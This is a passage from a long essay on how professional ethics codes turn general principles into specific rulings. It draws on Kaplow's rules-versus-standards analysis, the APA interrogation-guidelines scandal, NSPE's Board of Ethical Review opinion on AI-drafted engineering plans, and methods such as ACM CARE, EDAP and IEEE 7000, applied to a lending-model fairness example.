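| Drafting cost (D) | 120 hours | 300 hours |

The logging rule breaks even after 288 cases, which takes less than two months, but the launch rule would need ten cases, which would take twenty years. For launch decisions, the firm does better to keep the general principle and hold the meetings.

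A professional body can draft one rule for many firms. If a thousand firms face the launch decision as often as this one, a shared rule could save 15,000 hours a year, enough to justify a great deal of drafting. But n counts only cases of the same kind, and a thousand firms will include some that diagnose illnesses and some that filter websites. Kaplow argues that standards do best when behaviour varies so much that any particular scenario is rare. That fairly describes computing as a whole, though perhaps not credit scoring.

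The number of formal complaints is a poor guide to how often people face a decision. Kaplow notes that an activity may be very frequent even when hardly any disputes about it reach a court, partly because many people comply. So even if ACM's committee seldom hears a complaint about logging, developers may still have to decide about it often.

A long list of rules need not burden everyone. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which roads lorries may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers safely ignore these rules, while those who regularly carry such loads have good reason to learn them. A code could similarly contain detailed provisions on credit models that only people who build such models would read. This answers one common objection to detailed codes, but only if the right people know the provisions exist.

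The saving per case is the hardest quantity to estimate. The table includes only staff time, and preventing one leak of customers' addresses may be worth more than all the time saved. But a rule is sometimes wrong. Suppose that in one case out of fifty, engineers investigating a fraud need an email address in the log and lose ten hours without it. That loss averages 12 minutes per case and cuts the saving from 25 minutes to 13. If the rule is wrong in one case out of twenty, the average loss is 30 minutes, so the rule loses more time than it saves. A high n then increases the total loss, because the firm repeats the mistake more often.

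### What detail costs

Specific rules can also make evasion easier. Kaplow, who generally favours rules for frequent activities, concedes that setting out more detail in advance can be a problem where people want to evade the law, as with taxes, because it helps them see how. Uncertainty may then be useful. But Kaplow also observes that people devise complicated schemes to get around simple laws, and that stopping these schemes may require more detail.

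Suppose ACM's fairness provision forbade a gap of more than two percentage points between the rates at which a model wrongly refuses different groups. In the lending-model case, the quickest way to comply would be to make the model worse for group A, raising that group's rate from 6 to 10 per cent. Group B's rate would still be 12 per cent, so the gap would be two points. The model would refuse 400 more creditworthy people each year, and nobody in group B would be better off.

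A practitioner who cared about fairness would probably see that this was absurd, but a manager focused on passing the check might look only at the number. The drafters could add that nobody may close the gap by treating one group worse. That would rule out this trick, but it might also prohibit the honest retraining, which makes the model slightly worse for group A too. They would then need to define retraining and make an exception for it. Under the general principle, people can at least argue that a change that helps no one doesn't count as being fair.

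Specific rules also go out of date. The firm's logging rule names three kinds of customer detail, which may have been all its programs handled when someone wrote the rule. If the firm later adds a customer support chatbot, the conversations may include illnesses, debts or divorces, none of which is on the list. A developer guided only by "the minimum necessary" might hesitate before logging all this. One who had the list might check it, find nothing about illnesses and carry on, much as people did in Mulder and colleagues' studies when a rule did not name the act they were considering.

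Kaplow does not think obsolescence is a decisive objection to rules, because lawmakers can revise them. Tax codes, for example, are precise and change often. A rule is less valuable if it may soon change, but it can still guide people in the meantime. This argument depends on how quickly someone revises the rule. A firm can amend its logging rule in a week, but ACM took twenty-six years to replace its 1992 code. A detailed rule about machine learning in the 2018 code might by now be badly out of date. The actual wording, "extraordinary care", has aged better but tells practitioners less.

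### The psychologists' interrogation guidelines

The strongest warning against general wording comes from psychology. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government authorised "enhanced interrogation techniques" for prisoners it held abroad. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used waterboarding, sleep deprivation and stress positions, which force a prisoner to hold a painful posture. The Defense Department authorised similar techniques, except waterboarding. Psychologists took part in some of these interrogations, and in June 2005 the American Psychological Association convened a task force on whether they could do so ethically. After meeting for three days, the task force produced a report with twelve guidelines. These allowed psychologists to take part in interrogations, but not in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The association's board adopted the guidelines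 within a week.

Critics inside and outside the association objected for years that these guidelines set hardly any limits. In November 2014 the board hired a law firm to investigate, and David Hoffman led the inquiry. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Report to APA*, concluded that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to issue "loose, high-level ethical guidelines" that restricted the department no more than its own rules did. They identified Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, as the leading official on its side and Morgan Banks, a senior army psychologist and task force member, as the key official on the department's side. They found that the association mainly wanted to curry favour with the department, which employed many psychologists and funded much of their research, but also wanted good publicity and no restraint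 on the profession's growth. They found that association officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided learning more, but did not find that these officials knew of the enhanced interrogation programme.

The force of a ban on torture depends on what counts as torture. In 2002 the US Justice Department advised the CIA that physical pain amounted to torture only if it matched the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, and that psychological harm had to last for months or years. This advice was public by the time the task force met, so Hoffman and colleagues argue that the word "torture" on its own could not draw a meaningful line. The task force's small civilian minority wanted to tie the guidelines to international human rights law, but the majority from the Defense Department resisted. An earlier draft would have barred psychologists from using techniques that deliberately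 caused psychological distress, though with a large exception. The final version instead contained wording that Banks had written by hand, which did not bar these techniques.

The investigators asked Behnke and Banks separately whether certain stress positions would be acceptable under the guidelines, which used the formula "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". Neither could give a clear answer from the text. Behnke struggled to say which positions were safe, then argued that they would probably not be effective anyway. Banks went through the four words in order. He thought legality depended on which government pronouncement was in force, and that the positions violated the principles of the association's ethics code but perhaps none of its enforceable rules. He eventually suggested that making a prisoner hold a push-up might be permissible, while hanging one from a ceiling would be degrading.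 He admitted that he based this distinction on his own experience rather than on a definition in the report.

If the people who shaped a text cannot work out what it permits, practitioners under orders are unlikely to do better. Banks later told the investigators that the guidelines were "not remotely sufficient" on their own, but had helped to establish a six-week training course for psychologists in this role. Training can give meaning to a general principle, as Hardman and Hutchinson argue about doctors, but in this case the army would have decided what the guidelines meant.

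Behnke defended the lack of detail with the usual argument about loopholes. If the task force had listed forbidden techniques and missed one, interrogators could have taken the omission as permission. Hoffman and colleagues reply that the drafters could have declared the list incomplete and stated the principle behind it. The association's ethics committee did this in March 2007, before the association banned specific techniques later that year. Their reply is sensible, but the experiments on combined rules suggest that people might still pay more attention to the list than to the principle.

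Behnke also pointed out that other professional bodies had not listed techniques either. Hoffman and colleagues show that those bodies made their rules definite in other ways. The American Medical Association defined coercive interrogation as threatening or causing harm through physical injury or mental suffering, and the American Psychiatric Association barred its members from taking part in such interrogations, so neither needed a list. Both statements date from 2006, after the task force met, so it could not have ignored them, but they show what it could have written. The British Psychological Society, however, had published a definition of torture with examples four months before the task force met.

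Others on the task force thought the detail belonged elsewhere. Banks considered the *Army Field Manual* a better place to settle, for instance, how long an interrogator may keep a prisoner awake. Larry James, another military psychologist, wanted the document to be aspirational and feared that strict limits would spread to ordinary police work, where they might bar interrogators from raising their voices. He said his own test was whether he would accept a technique being used on his wife or son.

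A code can often reasonably leave details to another body, as the ACM Code does in its rule that practitioners should respect the law. This works badly when the code is supposed to restrain that body's conduct. For example, a psychologist who looked to the government for the meaning of "torture" would have found the Justice Department's definition.

A clear rule would also have helped psychologists who wanted to object. Under the guidelines, they had to keep interrogations safe while also helping to make them effective. Hoffman and colleagues point out that unless an outside body has set a limit, a psychologist who tells an interrogator to stop is offering a personal judgement, which is easy to dispute. Banks and James themselves described how commanders at Guantánamo Bay had pressed John Leso, a psychologist there, to devise an interrogation plan that made him uncomfortable. A published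 ban might not have stopped the pressure, but he could have cited it.

The people the investigators blamed dispute the findings. The Society for Military Psychology's *The Hoffman Report*, a page on the website of the association's military division, collects their replies. In October 2015 Banks, James and two others called Hoffman's work "a rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief that ignores key facts". They complained mainly that it omitted "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines already in force for interrogations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantánamo. The division set up its own task force, which also questioned the report's accuracy. *A Rebuttal to Banks et al. and APA's Division 19 Task Force*, which Transcend published, answered both. In April 2016 the association rehired Hoffman to consider the Defense Department's policies, and former chairs of its ethics committee objected that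 he would be reviewing his own work.

If the department's rules were as strict as Banks and the others maintain, copying them was less sinister than Hoffman and colleagues suggest. But Hoffman and colleagues describe the department's existing guidance as also high-level, with no ban on stress positions or sleep deprivation. Even if Banks and the others are right, the association's own wording is no clearer. Psychologists had to look to the department's rules to find their limits, and the department could change those rules without asking them.

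The case is weaker evidence that vague wording causes misconduct. The abuses began before the guidelines existed, and according to Hoffman and colleagues, the drafters wanted loose wording, so their aims produced the looseness. People with such aims can use specific wording too. One guideline barred psychologists from using a prisoner's medical record "to the detriment of the individual's safety and well-being", which is fairly precise but doesn't forbid them to read it. In October 2006 military psychologists complained about being excluded from a meeting about prisoners' health. Behnke told them that attending would breach another guideline, against mixing the roles of carer and consultant. One of them replied that the guideline on medical records permitted it, since they would not use the information against anyone. Banks agreed that the task force had worded the report to avoid ruling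 this out.

In August 2015, a month after the investigation became public, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to prohibit psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Nobody now has to decide whether a particular stress position is degrading, because psychologists may not help with the interrogation at all. The ban is clear because it makes few distinctions, but that also means it excludes a psychologist who would have advised the interrogator to win the prisoner's trust. The Society for Military Psychology objects that the ban prevents its members from helping to protect the country, and in January 2016 the Defense Department asked the association to consider the department's concerns.

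## How do established professions turn general provisions into rulings?

The psychologists' association replaced its vague guidelines with a ban, but most professions keep their broad provisions and gradually decide what those provisions mean in particular cases. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) calls the objection that principles leave cases undecided "old news", and *Ethical Assurance* (2021) asks each project to work out how its principles apply and how the people affected would interpret them. Philosophers have described two main methods for applying principles to cases.

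### Narrowing a principle and comparing cases

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed the method of specification in 1990, as an alternative to weighing principles against each other by intuition. Specification narrows a general principle by stating who must do what, when, and with what exceptions, while keeping the principle's purpose. A hospital might start with "respect confidentiality" and narrow it to "do not reveal a diagnosis without the patient's consent, except to protect someone the patient has seriously threatened". A doctor can then warn the threatened person without breaching one principle to satisfy another.

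Richardson held that a specification is justified if it makes a person's principles fit together better. The main objection is that several incompatible specifications may do this equally well. Another hospital could allow warnings only to the police, or only when the threat names a victim, and its principles would be just as coherent. Choosing between these versions seems to require the same weighing that specification was supposed to replace. A defender can reply that the weighing is now done openly, and that the result also applies to the next patient. The list of exceptions may never be complete, as Furlan argues, but a hospital can add to it when a new kind of case arises.

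Casuistry works in the opposite direction. A casuist starts from a settled case and asks how the new one differs and whether the difference matters. For instance, nearly everyone agrees that an engineer should not sign drawings that nobody has checked, but the answer is less obvious if a trusted colleague or a computer program has checked them. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, after working with an American commission on medical research whose members often agreed about cases while disagreeing about principles. Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, classes casuistry as "bottom-up" because it relies on moral intuitions rather than moral theories.

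The usual objection to reasoning from settled cases is that any two cases are alike in some respects, and nothing in a settled case shows which respects matter. Critics have called such judgements of similarity subjective. Verheyen and Peterson (2020) tested this by presenting ten cases about technology to 475 students taking a course in engineering ethics. They found that the students' judgements of moral similarity formed patterns that corresponded to moral principles, which is some evidence that the judgements aren't arbitrary. But the course may have taught the students what to look for, and people can agree about a resemblance that is morally irrelevant.

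### The engineers' Board of Ethical Review

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) uses both methods. According to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published*, the society set up its Board of Ethical Review in June 1954 because engineers and local branches kept asking what its code meant in specific circumstances. The first published case, in 1958, concerned questionable conduct on a hydroelectric project financed by the World Bank. The board now has seven members, all licensed engineers appointed by the society's president, and NSPE says it has issued more than 650 opinions. It published four new ones in 2025, according to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review* (2025).

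An opinion contains the facts, one or more questions, the text of the relevant provisions, a comparison with earlier opinions and answers to the questions. Engineers can search the collection by provision. Under provision III.9, on giving credit for work, NSPE lists opinions about patents, about claiming credit for a former employer's projects and, most recently, about AI. Davis, who has used the opinions in teaching, told NSPE that they show engineers how to discuss their profession's obligations.

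The board often reaches its conclusion by explaining why a precedent does not fit. In one recent case, a senior manager told an engineer to produce a modified version of a questionable design, and the engineer left the firm without saying anything. According to NSPE, engineers in two similar cases from the 1990s had blown the whistle, so the board had to consider how to judge an engineer who had said nothing. The board also noted that the code binds only engineers and that the facts did not show whether the manager was one.

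An engineer who finds an old NSPE opinion cannot be sure how much weight it has. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 are there for historical purposes and may no longer be valid. Yet in a 2025 case about cheap temporary shelters that a charity might end up using permanently, the board still turned to a 1965 opinion for guidance.

### An opinion on AI, from facts to ruling

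NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A". A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and designs for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A entered the client's information into AI software and had it draft both the report and the designs, without telling the client.

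Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client was satisfied with the report, although it read as if two people had written it. But the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board connected each provision to particular facts.

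| Provision of the NSPE code | Facts the board relied on | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Work only in areas of competence (I.2, II.2.a) | Several years' experience in environmental engineering | Satisfied |
| Avoid deceptive acts (I.5) | No false claim about qualifications, and no errors in the report's AI-generated text | Satisfied |
| Sign only documents prepared under one's direction and control (II.2.b) | Thorough checking of the report, cursory checking of the plans | Satisfied for the report, at risk for the plans |
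| Do not reveal a client's information without consent (II.1.c) | Client's data entered into the AI software without permission | Breached |
| Give credit for engineering work (III.9) | No citations of technical authorities in the report | Breached |
| Follow state registration laws (III.8.a) | Plans sealed without adequate supervision of how they were made | Breached |

The board concluded that using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Using it for the plans was not unethical in itself, but Engineer A acted unethically by not staying in "responsible charge" of them before applying the seal, the stamp a licensed engineer uses to take responsibility for a document.

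These answers are far more useful than "avoid deceptive acts". An engineer who reads them learns to get the client's permission before uploading data and to check AI-generated plans at least as carefully as a junior colleague's.

The board was less clear about how much checking is enough. It contrasted thorough with cursory review, which suggests that a thorough review of the plans would have been acceptable. But it also quoted the society's definition of responsible charge as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", which also excludes reviewing drawings only after somebody else has prepared them. Even a perfect check of finished AI plans might not meet that definition. On confidentiality, the board treated entering data into "open-source" AI software as much the same as making it public. That may be right for some online services, but an engineer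 can run open-source software on a private computer without sending the data anywhere.

The board's answer on disclosure is the most confusing. In the discussion, the board argued that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under provision III.9. But in the conclusion, it found no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it, and only recommended that engineers consider doing so.

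The confusion seems to come from the board's analogies. It compared AI to computer-aided drafting, which it had approved in 1990. Engineers do not normally tell clients which drafting program they used, so this analogy suggests that they need not disclose their use of AI. The board also compared AI to an intern, whose work an engineer has to supervise, and to a colleague whose significant contribution deserves credit. The colleague analogy supports disclosure, but the board did not decide which resemblance mattered more. Critics find this same weakness in casuistry. The precedent is also hard to trace. The opinion cites Case 83-3 for the duty to acknowledge contributions, but the magazine version, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), cites Case 98-3, which is about an engineer who bought a CD-ROM and began offering design services without any experience.

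### McLaren's study of the opinions

Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, studied a large set of the board's opinions to find out how experts connect abstract provisions with facts. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003), he argued that no formula can define a provision like "direction and control" precisely enough to deduce answers from it. The board instead defines the provision by pointing to facts to which it applies. After Case 24-2, for instance, it covers checking an AI-written report against the literature. McLaren calls this kind of definition by instances an extensional definition.

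Case 24-2 contains most of the obvious techniques the board uses to turn general provisions into rulings. The board ties a provision to a specific fact, as in each row of the table. It applies two provisions together, borrows a definition from another document, and considers how different facts would change the answer, as when it adds that the contract might require disclosure. It also cites a precedent and explains how the new case differs. Engineer A, unlike the buyer of the CD-ROM, was competent in the field, so the board had to find the fault in the supervision instead.

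McLaren built a program, SIROCCO, to test whether these links help with new cases. People first describe a case in a limited formal language, and the program then retrieves past cases and provisions that may be relevant (McLaren and Ashley, 1999, *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*). It was meant to assist engineers and students, and it does not recommend a decision.

To measure what the links contribute, McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked them. The full version was better at predicting which provisions and precedents were relevant to a new case. Because the two versions differed only in the information about how the board had applied its provisions, this result suggests that the opinions add something readers could not get from the code alone. The full version also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the opinions. That comparison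 is less informative, and beating a text search in 2003 is less impressive now that language models can find related cases whose wording is quite different.

Finding the right precedent is only the first step. A program could retrieve every opinion the board cited in Case 24-2, and its user would still have to decide whether AI is more like drafting software or a colleague.

### Lawyers, Quebec's engineers and British civil engineers

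Bar associations in the United States also publish reasoned ethics opinions that interpret lawyers' rules of professional conduct. The American Bar Association's July 2024 opinion on generative AI covers the same problem of client information as Case 24-2. It requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, because the tool might later reveal that information to someone else. This test is better than the engineers' because it depends on what the software does with the data, not on whether it is open source.

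A bar association can also collect its guidance in one place. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines for topics such as verifying AI-assisted work, recording conversations, obtaining consent and charging fees. It is 96 pages long, so a lawyer will probably look up one guideline rather than read it all.

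In Quebec, the engineers' code of ethics is a legal regulation, and a disciplinary council rules on complaints that an engineer has breached it. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) reports that the council's decisions have been public since June 2001, and sorts those from 2010 to 2024 by the article violated. Such decisions show what the code means when people dispute the facts, whereas NSPE's board takes a summary of the facts as given. But a council can only rule on the complaints it receives, so a question that nobody complains about stays open.

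The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) addressed AI by revising its code. According to ICE, the April 2026 code covers disruptive technologies and gives specific guidance on how members should maintain integrity and accountability when using them. It also requires every member to give the environment full regard, on a par with health and safety, and names bullying and harassment for the first time. ICE's ethics committee looked at what other professional bodies had done before drafting. Members know where to find a rule in the code, but if it is unclear, they may have to wait for the next revision. Paula McMahon, who chairs the committee, said the real test was how the rest of the membership would use and interpret the document.

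These bodies mostly address professionals who use AI in their own work. The practitioner in the lending-model case builds AI for someone else to use, and would find little in Case 24-2 or the New York guidelines about when to release a model with a known fault.

### What ACM offers instead

ACM has some of the same mechanisms, including a committee that interprets its Code and hears complaints. Its booklet contains fictional case studies, and ACM also mentions a larger collection online and a blog, "Ask an Ethicist", to which people can submit problems from their own work.

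The case studies follow a four-step method called CARE. Readers consider who is affected, analyse how the Code applies, review the possible actions, and evaluate the decision. The last step includes asking, as a casuist would, how the decision might serve as a foundation for similar future cases.

One of the cases comes close to a ruling. Rogue Services, an internet host, keeps its clients online "no matter what". Most of them distribute spam and malicious software, but some are honest shops. After the company refuses repeated requests to act, a group of security firms and government organisations writes a worm (a self-spreading program) to destroy the malicious services. Provision 2.8 allows unauthorised access only when "compelled by the public good". The analysis finds the worm consistent with this provision. However, it suggests that professionals should attack only when other approaches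 have failed, and that the group should take extra precautions to protect the honest clients.

These conditions make provision 2.8 much more specific. The analysis also compares the case with a real one from 2008, in which the hosting company McColo's internet provider disconnected it, disrupting several of the world's largest networks of hijacked computers. A casuist would ask whether Rogue's provider could have done the same, because then the worm would have been unnecessary. The analysis leaves this question open and concludes that the role of computing professionals in disrupting such services "is not settled".

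ACM does not appear to publish reasoned rulings. Its page on the committee lists conference papers and talks among recent activities, including one on misapplying a code of ethics, but no decided complaints or formal interpretations. The case studies are fictional and meant for teaching. "Ask an Ethicist" is closer to NSPE's board because its questions come from practitioners. But an advice column sets precedent only if later answers have to follow earlier ones or explain why they don't. If the committee decided that a client is an "appropriate party" under provision 2.5, a practitioner at another firm would have no obvious place to look up the decision.

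### Rewriting provision 2.5 for the lending model

Without a ruling, a firm can specify a provision for itself. Provision 2.5, with its "extraordinary care" and its duty to report major risks to "appropriate parties", leaves most of the details open. The firm in the lending-model case, whose model wrongly refuses 6 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 12 per cent in group B, could turn this into the following rule:

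> The test lead measures how often the credit model wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants in each group, using at least 2,000 creditworthy applicants per group. This is done before the firm releases the model and whenever the bank changes the score an applicant needs. If the rates differ by more than two percentage points, the test lead reports both rates to the bank's risk officer within five working days, and nobody uses the model until a retrained version passes. A retrained version passes only if the gap is within the limit and the total number of wrongful refusals has not risen. If a manager blocks the report, the test lead takes it to the firm's technical director and, after two more working days, sends it to the bank directly. As an exception, the bank may agree in writing to use the model for up to six weeks during retraining if it wrongly refuses a smaller share of every group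 than the bank's current process does. The bank then switches it off unless a retrained version has passed.

Under this rule, the test lead has to report the gap. The bank may launch the model at once if it agrees in writing, because both error rates are below the loan officers' 15 per cent. The retrained model, with an error rate of 8 per cent in each group, would then replace the first one. Each addition to provision 2.5 has a drawback.

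| Addition | What provision 2.5 has | What the rule has | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | "Computing professionals" | The test lead | Colleagues may stop looking for problems themselves |
| Trigger | "Frequent reassessment" | A release or a change in the required score | The rule misses gradual changes in who applies |
| Threshold | "Major risk" | A gap of more than two points | The firm needs more test data, and a gap of 1.9 points passes |
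| Deadline | None | Five working days | There is less time to find a mistake in the test |
| Escalation | "Appropriate parties" | The technical director, then the bank's risk officer | The firm has to authorise the disclosure in advance |
| Exception | None | Six weeks, with the bank's written consent | The model refuses some people in group B whom a loan officer would have approved |

The threshold costs more than it seems to. The case so far has treated the error rates as known, but a real team estimates them from a sample. Suppose the retrained model really does refuse 8 per cent in both groups, and the team tests it on n creditworthy applicants from each. The standard error of the measured gap is

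√(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / n).

With 1,000 applicants per group, this is about 1.2 percentage points, so a perfectly even model would exceed the two-point limit about one time in ten. With 2,000 per group, the risk falls to about one in fifty, which is why the rule requires that many. Even then, a model with true rates of 7 and 10 per cent would pass about one time in eight. A stricter limit would catch more such models but also stop more good ones.

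The condition on total refusals prevents anyone from closing the gap by making the model worse for group A. It allows the retraining, which reduces the total from 1,800 a year to 1,600. But it would also block a model that wrongly refused 9.5 per cent of each group, or 1,900 people. Some would find that model fairer than the present one and think equal treatment worth 100 extra refusals. By including the condition, which looks like a technical safeguard, the drafters have decided against that view.

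The exception does the most to resolve the original dispute, because the firm can now launch early without trusting the manager to finish the retraining. If the retraining fails, the loan officers take over again, as they would have continued to do if the firm had waited. Launching early therefore leads to fewer wrongful refusals in both groups, whether or not the retraining succeeds.

This only works if the bank switches the model off, and by then it will have a good reason not to, because going back to the loan officers would mean about 23 more wrongful refusals a week and leave both groups worse off. The firm has to accept that possible loss to make the deadline credible, and the bank may well ask for an extension instead.

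The exception also won't persuade anyone who regards fairness as a limit on what professionals may do for the sake of good results. They could write a rule that bars every model with a gap above two points from use, and it would be just as faithful to provision 2.5. The objection to specification therefore applies here, since the provision gives no reason to prefer either version. Choosing a rule in advance still helps the firm, because the test lead no longer has to wonder whether the bank is an "appropriate party", and the manager cannot invent a standard after seeing the results.

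A ruling would be easier to write than this rule. ACM's committee could decide that when a model wrongly refuses one group twice as often as another, the gap "might result in major risk" and the client who will use the model must be told. The ruling would need no threshold or sample size, and developers of medical or hiring software could reason from it by analogy. It would not settle what to do about wrongful refusal rates of 7 and 10 per cent until someone submitted such a case. Practitioners might wait a long time for the answer, since NSPE's opinion on AI drafting tools appeared in its magazine in 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT.

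## Which procedures have software and AI teams tried?

Writing a rule like the one for the lending model takes a lot of work, and a firm would have to do it for each product. Professional bodies and researchers have designed procedures to help a team get from a general principle to a decision by setting out whom to consider, what to discuss and what to write down. None of these procedures determines the decision, because two teams can follow the same steps conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions.

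### ACM's 29 questions

ACM's *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (2021) applies the CARE method from ACM's case booklet to decisions that a team has yet to make. It contains 29 questions under four headings: Consider, Analyze, Review and Evaluate.

Under Consider, the team identifies who might gain or lose from a proposed solution, who can act, and which experts from outside computing it needs. It looks for past injustices that are easy to miss. It also lists alternative solutions and their main consequences for everybody affected. Under Analyze, it examines the rights, obligations and technical facts that bear on each alternative, and identifies the relevant parts of the Code.

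In the Review step, the team considers authority, company policy and how other people are likely to react. It then chooses the most compelling alternative and plans how to limit any harm it cannot avoid. If somebody thinks of a new alternative at this point, the team goes back to the first two steps. In the Evaluate step, the team checks which alternative seems fairest, explains the trade-offs, and plans how to tell those affected and monitor the results.

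This improves on the methods that Whitbeck criticised for starting with a fixed set of options, because the team has to look for alternatives twice. But like the Code, the guide is least helpful when stakeholders' interests conflict. One of its 29 questions is "How will conflicting stakeholder interests be addressed?", which is the question a practitioner in a dilemma needs answered.

The questions also take a long time to answer, because one question can require many answers. In the lending-model case, a team might compare four options for five parties (the two groups of applicants, the bank, its loan officers and the firm). It would then have to answer the question about consequences twenty times, and more if it separates short-term from long-term effects, as the guide suggests. A busy team will probably answer only for the parties it already had in mind.

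ACM reports no trial of the method, but some teachers use it. Bemidji State University's *Adding Responsible CS to a Programming Assignment* provides a CARE template that fits almost any programming exercise, with one marking scheme for beginners and another for students who have done such exercises before. Teachers could use the marks to track whether students get better at answering the questions, but not whether they later build different software.

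### Deliberation during development

Gogoll and colleagues argue that codes cannot guide developers through conflicts of values. They propose an alternative, Ethical Deliberation in Agile Processes (EDAP), which they developed at bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation. Agile teams build software in short cycles called sprints, which typically last two weeks. At the start of each sprint, the team chooses work from the backlog, a list that a "product owner" keeps in order of priority. Gogoll and colleagues think this way of working suits ethics because many problems become visible only once a team is making detailed design choices.

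As Gogoll and colleagues describe it, EDAP has three stages. In the descriptive stage, the team collects the values that might matter, from codes of ethics, the company, society and its own members. In the normative stage, it examines those values critically, asking whether it would want the feature in all similar situations, whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and which attitudes the software encourages or undermines in its users. In the applied stage, the team looks for a technically possible design that fits its conclusions.

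EDAP's developers illustrate the applied stage with a talking doll that connects to the internet. An eavesdropper could tell from the doll's data traffic when a child is playing with it, and therefore when somebody is home. One developer suggests hiding the pattern by sending dummy data at random times. This makes the privacy worry an ordinary engineering task, and nobody has to give up anything important. Many ethical problems in software are probably like this, and for those a regular occasion to raise them may be all a team needs.

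Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2020), in *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse*, divide the process into eight phases and work through a harder example. A call centre records conversations to train its staff, and a client wants software that detects emotions in the recordings so that trainers can find aggressive calls. The team notes that the company has misused employee data before, and that such software classifies emotions correctly at most 77.1 per cent of the time, against 85.7 per cent for people.

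The team in the example might then put the client's interests above an unlikely misuse of the data, or it might refuse to have its name associated with a product that violates human dignity. Zuber and colleagues do not indicate which conclusion is right and leave the decision to the team, as long as it states its reasons clearly enough for others to follow.

### The lending model in eight phases

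The lending team can use the same eight phases to decide what to do during the six weeks of retraining.

| Phase | What the lending team can establish | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System | Who is affected, and which options exist | Which options are realistic |
| 2. Values | Less harm, fairness and openness, all from the ACM Code, and the firm's interest in an early launch | Which of these are binding |
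| 3. Biases | The model does worse for group B, and the bank will not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid | How to detect errors after launch |
| 4. Conflicts | Fewer wrongful refusals conflict with equal treatment | Which comes first |
| 5. Ethical theories, if phase 4 fails | The arguments from duty, consequences and professional character | Which argument wins |
| 6. Judgement | Whether to go ahead or return to phase 2 | When to stop going back |
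| 7. Feasibility | Retraining takes six weeks | How large a remaining gap is acceptable |
| 8. Verification | Both groups need testing again | How many applicants to test, and what counts as passing |

The first phase is quite productive, but it can leave a team still arguing about fairness. A team that lists its technical options may well think of asking loan officers to review the applications the model rejects. Suppose the officers correct half of the wrongful refusals in each group. The error rate falls from 6 to 3 per cent in group A and from 12 to 6 per cent in group B, and over six weeks about 104 creditworthy people are wrongly refused instead of 208. That is much better for everyone, but group B's error rate is still twice group A's. The bank could close the gap by reviewing only group B's rejections, which would leave both rates at 6 per cent. But it would then be treating applicants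 differently because of their group, which the law may forbid, and group A would lose the benefit of a review.

The ACM Code gives a clearer answer than EDAP on whether to tell the bank about the gap, even though Gogoll and colleagues regard codes as raw material for deliberation. A team could write in phase 4 that the launch date matters more to it than the bank's wish to know, and it would have completed the phase just as the call-centre team did. The Code's duty of disclosure rules this out, provided the team lists that duty in phase 2 and treats it as binding.

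Phase 5 is unlikely to resolve the dispute, because the arguments from consequences and from duty lead back to the two original positions.

EDAP does have a rule for teams that cannot agree. If the discussion reaches its time limit, the team leaves the feature out of the next sprint and passes it to the product owner with a note of the disagreement. This keeps the work moving, and for most features it seems a sensible default. In the lending-model case, however, it amounts to a decision to wait, so the side that wanted to wait would get its way without persuading anyone. Each two-week sprint without the model means about 46 more wrongful refusals, and after three sprints the retrained model is ready and the team no longer has to decide.

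It is also unclear whether the launch is the team's decision. Gogoll and colleagues confine EDAP to choices that developers control, although a developer who notices that management has overlooked something important has a duty to raise it. Zuber and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same people, let the development team decide whether to build a system and how it should be used, which few managers would accept.

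The only available report of teams using EDAP comes from *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (2023), which tested software that shows employees who has looked at their data. Twelve master's students in computer science worked in four teams for three months. They received instruction in EDAP and updated a report on their deliberations every two weeks. The study calls EDAP an effective tool for encouraging reflection, but it describes no comparison with teams that worked without EDAP, and the students wrote the reports because their course required them to. Alexander Pretschner worked on both the study and EDAP, so the favourable verdict isn't independent.

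The EDAP project ended in December 2025. bidt's *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)* lists academic papers and a textbook among the project's results, but no company trial.

### Tracing a requirement back to a value

IEEE 7000, a more formal approach, is a standard that sets out a process for finding out what people value and turning those values into requirements that engineers can build and test. IEEE published it in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it a year later.

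A team following the standard first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then asks those people, or their representatives, what benefits and harms they expect, using questions drawn from several ethical theories. A "value lead" guides this work. The team groups the answers under values, then ranks the values and records them in a register. It derives ethical requirements from the values, and technical and organisational requirements from the ethical ones, giving most attention to the greatest risks.

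Each requirement stays linked to the value behind it, which engineers call traceability. In the lending-model case, applicants might say they want a fair chance of a loan. The team could turn this into a requirement that creditworthy people in both groups have nearly the same chance of approval, and then into a limit of two percentage points on the gap, tested before each release. If someone later proposes raising the limit to four points, the team can look up why it exists and whose concern it protects.

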